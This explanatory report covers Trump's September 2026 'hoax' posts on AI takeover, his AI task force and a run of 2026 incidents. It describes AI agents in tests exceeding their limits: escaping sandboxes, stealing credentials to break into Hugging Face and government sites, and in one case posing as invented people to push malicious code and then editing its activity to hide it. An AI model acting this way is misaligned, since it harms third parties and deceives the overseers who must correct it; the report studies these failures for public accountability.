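# Trump's AI "hoax" posts and his task force's work on rogue AI agents, September to November 2026

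## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump, the US president, wrote on social media that warnings of artificial intelligence (AI) taking over the world were a "hoax". In the weeks that followed, he set up a White House advisory group on AI (the task force), officially named the "Super Intelligence Force". On 12 November the task force discussed how AI developers, and industries such as banking and energy, should report AI incidents and cyberattacks carried out largely by AI. Two days later, the IBTimes UK article *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax' Before His Task Force Confronted Rogue* (2026) presented the post and the meeting as contradictory.

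Whether Trump's post conflicts with his task force's work depends on whether they concern the same danger. The post named AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, which is narrower than the "AI safety" that IBTimes UK's headline said he had dismissed. A president can think that a fantasy and still want power companies to report break-ins. But the same post also called "all other things bad" a hoax, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That phrase could cover almost anything, including the attacks his advisers discussed two months later.

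Wilkins (2026) saw a problem here before IBTimes UK did, reporting on 30 September in *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question* that Trump had broken off a press session when a reporter began to challenge him on the "hoax" claim.

### The sequence of events

- July 2026: AI agents running on OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, another AI company.
- 14 September: Trump posts that an AI takeover is a "hoax".
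- 19 September: Trump announces an "AI Force".
- 29 September: Trump signs an executive order on AI, and AI companies sign a voluntary agreement at the White House (the company accord).
- 4 October: Trump appoints Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead the task force.
- 15 October: The task force holds its first official meeting.
- 12 November: The task force discusses the reporting of AI incidents and AI-powered cyberattacks.

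The attack on Hugging Face was already public when Trump posted, and only five days separate the posts from the "AI Force" announcement. If Trump changed his mind, he probably did so in the second half of September, well before the meeting that IBTimes UK picked out.

### Agents, attacks and takeover

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a text window where programmers type instructions for a computer). A chatbot can write a recipe, but an agent asked to organise a dinner may look up the recipes, fill a basket at an online grocer and pay.

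A rogue agent is an AI agent that takes harmful action its operators did not authorise. An agent can be rogue without malice or any wish for freedom, for example if it breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

An AI-powered cyberattack is an attack in which AI does much of the work, whether or not a person ordered it. Suppose a thief tells an agent to break into a dentist's billing system and copy the patients' card numbers. The agent finds a weak spot, writes code to get through it and brings back the numbers. The attack is AI-powered because the agent did nearly all the work, but the agent is not rogue because it did what the person running it wanted. Suppose instead that the dentist's own bookkeeping agent, whose only job is to chase a missing payment, breaks into an insurer's computers to find it. That attack is also AI-powered, but this agent is rogue.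 In this second case, the police have no thief to look for, and the dentist may not know that anything has happened.

Takeover risk is the claimed danger that AI escapes human control on a scale that threatens humanity. A rogue agent loose in one company's servers is a much smaller danger, and someone could believe in rogue agents without believing in takeover risk. But the two were often discussed together in public, because people who worry about takeover treat the smaller events as evidence for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face attack in September as a reason to slow AI development, ABC News reported.

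Critical infrastructure means sectors whose failure endangers the economy or public safety, such as banking, energy and emergency services. It includes small organisations as well as large ones. In a June 2026 order, Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. AI was not a critical-infrastructure sector that summer. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal in August to make it one, which would open federal services and tools to the industry. Under the proposal, the lead agency would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the cybersecurity agency), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Partly because AI had no critical-infrastructure status, what a frontier developer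 should report is a separate question from what a bank or a power company should report.

### The revocation of Biden's order in 2025

Trump revoked the AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons Trump gave at the top of the document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI.

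Biden's order, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, covered a great deal, but its section on critical infrastructure comes closest to what Trump's advisers took up in November 2026. Under that section:

- Agencies with authority over critical infrastructure had to assess, within 90 days and then at least once a year, how the use of AI might expose those systems to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks.
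- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work a federal AI risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of such systems.
- Within 240 days of those guidelines, White House officials had to coordinate steps towards making them, or parts of them, mandatory.
- The department also had to set up an advisory board of AI experts from companies, universities and government, whose subjects included "incident response related to AI usage in critical infrastructure".

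That last item roughly describes the 12 November meeting. In January 2025, Trump cancelled the order behind one advisory body on AI incidents, and by October 2026 he had another such body.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and to write an action plan within 180 days. The plan came out in July 2025 and had three parts: faster innovation, AI infrastructure and international diplomacy. Trump was still combative about the revocation that December, when he wrote in another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

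Trump kept one part of the older cyber policy, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in a 2015 order. Biden's AI order had amended that order. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House confirming that he had revoked Biden's order, Trump added that the emergency remained in effect. Even at its most hands-off, when it saw AI regulation as an obstacle, the administration still treated cyberattacks as a matter for government.

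### The order and memorandum of June 2026

By spring 2026 frontier developers had models that could find serious software flaws and exploit them without help, and at scale. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the administration's change in approach to two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. The version he signed on 2 June was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

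That version, Executive Order 14409, appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required government agencies to act and made requests of companies. Within 30 days, officials had to strengthen the defences of military and national-security computer systems. The cybersecurity agency had to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems and give states and operators of critical infrastructure easier access to security tools. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Within 60 days, officials had to devise a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

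Developers could voluntarily ask the government whether a model in development met that threshold, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to pick those partners. A separate clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. It adds that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Even so, the press treated the order as a change of direction. Cameron (2026) did so in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* on the day of the signing,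 three and a half months before the "hoax" posts.

The order applies less clearly to rogue agents. The threshold for a covered model depends on how well the model can attack, not how reliably it follows instructions. The section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. That wording fits the thief with the dentist's card numbers but fits the bookkeeping agent badly, since nobody used that agent to break in.

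The Congressional Research Service describes the wider pattern as a move away from AI safety, which includes work on aligning models with human values, and towards AI security, which includes protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Rogue agents involve both, because the damage they do is a security matter, like any other intrusion, but the cause is the model's own behaviour, which safety researchers study. An administration that had dropped the word "safety" could therefore return to much of the same subject as cybersecurity without announcing a reversal.

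On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about adopting AI faster, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the main point. Agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing so they could adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. But the memorandum also requires the AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Agencies also had to prioritise research on controllability, and defence and intelligence officials had until early October to draw up a joint strategy for managing AI risk.

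Three months before Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, he signed a document that treats human control over AI as something the government must secure and test for. It would be a stretch to read this as a belief in takeover risk, since any army wants weapons it can control. The same document defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in its published text. The definition covers AI systems that lose data or perform worse than they should, whether through malfunction or attack. It does not clearly cover an agent that works properly while breaking into someone else's computers.

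The administration also went beyond voluntary measures by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July. ABC News called the suspension a temporary ban. In September, Trump boasted of having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The July group for sharing software flaws

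The White House announced the clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June, calling it Gold Eagle. Digital Policy Alert's *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative, implementing AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules* dates the announcement to 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. According to the White House (2026), the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through the cybersecurity agency) and the Department of War set it up with the White House and industry partners.

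Gold Eagle deals with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to get in. AI models now find these flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may spend time finding the same one. Under the June order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning so that participants do not duplicate work. It then checks whether reported flaws are real, decides which need repair first and helps distribute patches. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the group brings together leading AI developers and providers of essential services, and includes makers of open-source models. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, did not say which ones. Participation is voluntary.

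Reuters called the group the latest example of an administration "playing a more active role" after a hands-off start. In August, Nick Andersen, the acting director of the cybersecurity agency, praised Gold Eagle at a conference as a way to handle "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting and disclosure at scale", according to CyberScoop. His agency had a role in nearly every part of the June order, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it had none in the task force that autumn.

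A vulnerability report describes a weakness that could allow a break-in, or may already have allowed one that nobody noticed, while an incident report describes a known break-in. Neither the June order nor the Gold Eagle announcement required companies to tell the government when an AI agent had attacked someone, and this was still true in the month OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

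## The AI agents that attacked without orders in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and the datasets for training and testing them. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to break in. It is the best documented rogue-agent attack of the year because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of it. The attack also prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found more such attacks.

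### The July attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find security flaws in software and use them to break in. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it runs such tests before releasing a model to learn what safeguards the model will need. It switches off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it can see the most the model can do. It runs the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet.

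Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers with its filters on. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Agents got out onto the public internet on 8 July. In several separate test runs, they worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their exercises. They collected login details that were lying exposed online and used them, along with flaws in the site, to get into the company's own machines. Between 11 and 13 July they:

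- ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for the live site
- took passwords and keys for internal systems, including the staff messaging platform
- downloaded four private code repositories
- copied private files from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, one of them out of a user's account.

The agents went from one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. One agent also drafted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live product.

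Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack, through a monitoring system that uses AI to separate real alarms from routine ones. It went public on 16 July, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company reported the attack to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose agents they were or which model ran them. It tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the attacking agents. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model.

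On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm went off in OpenAI's own research systems. Staff investigating the alarm on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in on 21 July.

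Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models, and its published software was clean. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counted five customer datasets, apparently benchmark material, and cautioned that the agents may still have had the access to alter the published software. OpenAI wrote that the attack had not affected its own customers' data or its products, but acknowledged that the agents had also used an account at another company, which it did not name, to store stolen material. The agents had also broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

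Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article said the incident was still likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Others objected to how little OpenAI had told the public. By late July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth account, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points. Forlini (2026) drew this contrast in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full technical report later.

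### The warnings in May, June and early July

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later.

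The agents had also been leaving each other notes on that service, asking for files and sharing what they had learned. OpenAI wrote that the incident response leaders did not realize at the time that this was significant, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On 16 September, two days after Trump's "hoax" post, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. The finding came from researchers who had reviewed the activity, according to the Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

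According to OpenAI's chronology, on 13 May an agent used someone else's exposed access token, a string of characters that works like a password, to search Hugging Face for a file. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens and used them to set up a repository and a small web application on the site. These dates show two bursts of activity rather than a continuous two-month campaign. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent reaching the internet when it should not have.

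OpenAI said that the 26 May activity came from unrelated research and that it had no evidence linking it to the July attack. That may well be true, but a separate incident weakens the idea that the July attack was a freak result of asking a model to hack. The agent that borrowed a token on 13 May was looking for a protein database. It was much more like the dentist's bookkeeping agent, which had a routine job and a missing file, than like an agent in a hacking exercise.

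### Government websites

On 23 September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The site was a data portal for Medicare, the public health system that most Australians use. The agent reached both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, reported that the agents did not access individuals' medical records.

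Albanese said the breach had not spread through the government's network but was "obviously unacceptable". He also said officials had heard nothing about it for almost three months. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, the day AI companies signed the company accord at the White House, and conceded that it should have told the Australian government promptly after discovering the breaches.

The American cases are less clear. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Jay Clayton's old agency) during testing. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied an incident at the Department of Education and was more cautious about assigning blame. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government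 Sites* (2026) summarised its findings, which reached the press on 1 October. On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a department website and made one basic attempt to bypass its limits on what visitors can see.

The statistics appeared to match a question about school counsellors and bullying in a Google benchmark that tests how well AI can search for facts. Transluce told the department about the event on 25 September, 100 days later. A department spokesperson said a review had found no effect on its services. Transluce also found a similar attempt on Library and Archives Canada, apparently in May, by agents looking for divorce statistics. Canadian officials found no sign of a break-in.

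Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics fitted activity that others had already traced to the company. If Moon and Transluce were describing the same episode at the Department of Education, "infiltrated" is too strong a word.

### Google's and Anthropic's tests

In May, the outside security firm Irregular was testing the hacking skills of Google's Gemini model. Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, which it misidentified as part of the test. Google kept this from the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

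Google said this was "mistaken identity" rather than a model misbehaving. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," said Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, who did not name the companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also blamed human error, since Irregular had apparently set up the test wrongly. Gemini reportedly took no information.

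Gemini was already inside when it stopped. Stopping still counts for something, and OpenAI's agents did not stop at Hugging Face. Google's reason for staying quiet is also poor, because the owner of a website mainly wants to know that something got in. Whether the model was misaligned is a question for its developer.

After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests for cases of its own. On 30 July it reported three incidents, the earliest from April. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, wrote, "This is turning into something of a pattern."

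In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In another, an internal research model attacked outside systems.

The third did the most concrete harm. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers download from. The package was up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The hidden code took that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems, SecurityBrief US reported.

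Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search had missed a batch of records that staff found in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator. The records showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

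All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. This explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Anthropic later edited the record of a Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and in the replay the model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic called the behaviour in these incidents misaligned, and thought it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an agent when it tries to break out of a test, and alerts a person.

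Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described a milder set of cases. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access check, and worked around the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the real-world impact was minimal and rated the cases much less serious than its earlier ones. They still matter because some may have come from Anthropic's everyday internal use, where Claude's actions could not be excused as part of a hacking exercise.

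### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. It ran a hacking challenge for agents 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

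In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and ended every run within an hour. It found no real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

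AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do, so this was not an escape. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear solvable only by breaking the rules. Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any limits on their network access. AISI largely agreed, saying that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

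In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew that its targets were real. An agent that sincerely believed the maintainer was part of a game would be a badly supervised tool, which is roughly how Google presented Gemini. In October, AISI researchers tested this by recreating the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less marked results. These findings weaken the excuse that "it thought it was a test" for any of these incidents, because a model can reach that conclusion on bad grounds.

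### How far the cases fall short of a takeover

Where the agents' purpose is known, they were trying to finish a task by getting benchmark answers, school statistics or a missing file. People who set out to stop them did so quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, the staff had reported the prototype's whole family of models shut down, though six days later they found one little-used version they had missed. The agents had kept going for weeks because the people who saw the warnings did not understand them, not because the agents had fought off attempts to shut them down.

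Anthropic said in its defence that, in its own four incidents, Claude never strayed from the exercise, never worked with other agents and never hid what it had done. But in other cases, OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials to one another and developed rules for sorting their messages and settling conflicts, and Anthropic's own model hid what it had done in the British test.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model also used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Someone who fears a takeover would expect early signs like these, and Amodei could reasonably cite the Hugging Face attack in September. But criminal hackers also share stolen passwords and hide their tracks. No agent in these cases is known to have pursued a goal beyond its task, so the case for takeover risk still depends on arguments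 about what future models will do.

### How long the public waited

The delays below run from the first day of each act to its first public report. Where only the month of the act is known, the table gives a range.

| Developer and target | Date of act | Found by | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an outside system | January | Anthropic | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Anthropic: three incidents at outside companies | April (earliest) | Anthropic | 30 July | 91–120 days (earliest) |
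| Google: three companies' websites | May | Google knew; *Wall Street Journal* exposed it | 19 September | 111–141 days |
| Unconfirmed: Library and Archives Canada | May | Transluce | 1 October | 123–153 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, first activity | 13 May | Outside researchers | 16 September | 126 days |
| OpenAI: Australian health data portal | June | OpenAI | 23 September | 85–114 days |
| OpenAI: three US federal agencies' websites | 17 June (Education) | Transluce (Education) | 26 September | 101 days (Education) |
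| OpenAI: Hugging Face, main attack | 11 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: real people and projects, in the UK test | 25 July | AISI | 4 August | 10 days |
| Anthropic: various websites, some of them US government | No single date | Anthropic | 9 October | No single figure |

Two cases took no more than two weeks to become public, and in both, someone other than the developer raised the alarm. In one it was Hugging Face, the victim, and in the other it was AISI, which was running the test. Every other case with a known date took at least 85 days. The true record is probably worse, because the table includes only attacks that someone found.

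The long delays had different causes. Google knew what Gemini had done and chose not to publish it, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about a breach it had already discovered. Anthropic took seven months to notice what its model had done in January, then published within weeks. A duty to report incidents, which Trump's task force took up in November, could have shortened the delays at Google and OpenAI, but it would have done little about Anthropic's, because the company could not have reported a break-in it had not noticed.

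Trump changed course in September as more of these attacks became public. When he posted on the 14th, the public knew about Hugging Face, the British test and Anthropic's first four incidents, all of which had struck companies or private individuals. By the 29th, when he signed his executive order, the public also knew of a breach at an Australian government portal and attempts on three US agencies. These government cases may help explain the order, but they do not easily explain the "AI Force", which he announced on the 19th, before any of them was public.

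## What Trump called a hoax in September 2026

Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September were a reply to an essay Dario Amodei had published two days earlier, which asked the AI industry, including his own company Anthropic, to slow down. The heads of two rival companies backed Amodei over the weekend. Trump first responded to them in remarks on a trip to Ireland, then in a string of posts and a phone call to a conference in Los Angeles.

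### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei began with the good he thought AI could do, such as curing most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. ABC News highlighted two of his reasons: AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

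About 700 agents took part in that attack, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR that Franzen (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. The attack prompted a widely reported warning from Amodei, who worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that is controlled centrally and hard to remove. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

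Readers had new reasons to take this seriously. Earlier that month, researchers had revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, where they shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions. The day before the essay, Reuters reported that in May OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

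Amodei named the period from March to September 2027. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong, and a critic could fairly say that this makes his warning hard to test. Capturing the internet would also be hard to classify, since it would be a gigantic AI-powered cyberattack and, if nobody had ordered it, a rogue-agent attack too. It would come much closer to a takeover than anything that happened in 2026, though it need not threaten humanity's survival.

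Amodei set out a three-part plan but committed Anthropic only to the first part. The company would give outside safety evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have, so they could examine its systems and training and report incidents independently. This commitment did not pause any of Anthropic's development. In the later parts, developers would deliberately limit how fast their models improve and might eventually coordinate those limits with each other and with governments.

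Several hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. He accepted that pacing would have drawbacks, but thought that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, supported a slowdown too, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026).

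### Trump's remarks, posts and phone call

On Sunday 13 September, while in Ireland for a golf tournament at his family's resort, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He also suggested to reporters that he did not want to fall behind China, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. In neither remark did he dispute that AI could be dangerous. Someone could agree with all of Amodei's essay and still think that losing to China was the greater danger.

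On Monday morning Trump went further in a post that attacked Amodei by name and said the United States already had the only guardrail AI needed, Trump himself (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). The post ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", which Ewall-Wice (2026), in *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, took to be aimed at Amodei and others raising the alarm. More posts followed, three of them in quick succession, according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). The news agency AFP counted six that day in a story published by RTL Today as *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

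Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump told thousands of technology executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over". The two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had already described its risks as overblown. He also had money at stake, since a slower build-up of data centres would reduce demand for advanced chips, and stocks slipped that morning on that prospect.

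### What the word "hoax" was attached to

The statements of 14 September differ in their wording.

| Statement | What Trump called a hoax | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First post | Nothing, though he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres | Ewall-Wice |
| Post about industry leaders | "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" | ABC News, Stan |
| Another post | The claim that AI "is going to take over the World" | Raw Story |
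| "Hoax Buster" post | The idea that AI will destroy the world, with robots "marching into our Cities" | RTL Today |
| Call to the All-In Summit | Fears of an AI takeover | Basu |

Each time Trump used the word "hoax", he applied it to AI taking over. Only the phrase "all other things bad" goes further, and he probably did not mean it literally. It comes at the end of a list of catastrophes and seems to refer to more of the same. In his first post that day, Trump had also boasted of stopping AI "people" from doing bad things, which he could hardly have done if every bad thing about AI was invented.

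None of the passages that Scribner, Ewall-Wice, Basu and AFP quoted from the posts denies a cyberattack or an incident involving agents. Trump may have written about them in a passage that no reporter quoted. But reporters were looking for his most startling claims that day, and they would probably have quoted a denial of a break-in that OpenAI had publicly admitted.

This partly supports the view that "hoax" and "cyberattack reporting" were about different risks. But Amodei had warned of a cyberattack large enough to capture the internet. Trump replied by ridiculing robots in the streets and didn't address the cyberattack, the part of the warning his own advisers would have recognised. The quoted posts don't show whether he thought an internet-wide attack by agents was also a hoax.

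Some headlines described what Trump called a hoax more broadly than his posts did. ABC News wrote that he had called "AI risks" a hoax, Stan's headline used "AI safety fears", and two months later IBTimes UK used "AI safety". Raw Story's "AI apocalypse" was closer. Euronews' *Enter the Hoax Buster* (2026) used "AI concerns" in its headline but the more exact "AI extinction fears" in the summary underneath. The broader headlines have some basis, because Trump rejected the proposed remedies as well as the apocalyptic prediction. But he rejected the remedies on other grounds, which need to be tested separately.

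### Leaders who ask for ruinous rules

In the post about industry leaders, Trump asked when, "in the History of Business", anyone had seen them call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He plainly found the request suspicious, but he did not say what he thought their motive was.

One version of this suspicion is reasonable. Big companies sometimes welcome rules that seem burdensome, because they can afford the lawyers and inspectors needed to comply and their smaller rivals may not be able to. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that critics had accused Anthropic of this.

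But regulatory capture requires rules that benefit Anthropic, and Trump assumed in his question that the rules would destroy it. If he was right, Amodei was arguing against his own interest, which is usually a reason to believe someone. Trump could answer that the executives were bluffing, asking for strict rules while expecting mild ones. His phrase "if strongly implemented" may hint at this.

Their requests were also far from ruinous. A company that lets in outside evaluators has to give up some privacy and spend some staff time. Altman asked the government for diplomacy. Amodei had gone further in June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that even more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat. If the government could block models, a developer could lose an important product, but Trump's administration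 had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, and the company survived.

Amodei continued to make his case on 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes proposed principles for AI legislation.

### The race with China

Trump's argument about China was simpler. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy".

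A voluntary slowdown restrains only the companies that join it. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, Chinese companies, which Washington can neither inspect nor ban, will still build the dangerous models, perhaps a little later. Anyone who expects AI to decide military and economic power will see that as the worst outcome. Altman thought pacing was worth doing despite its drawbacks.

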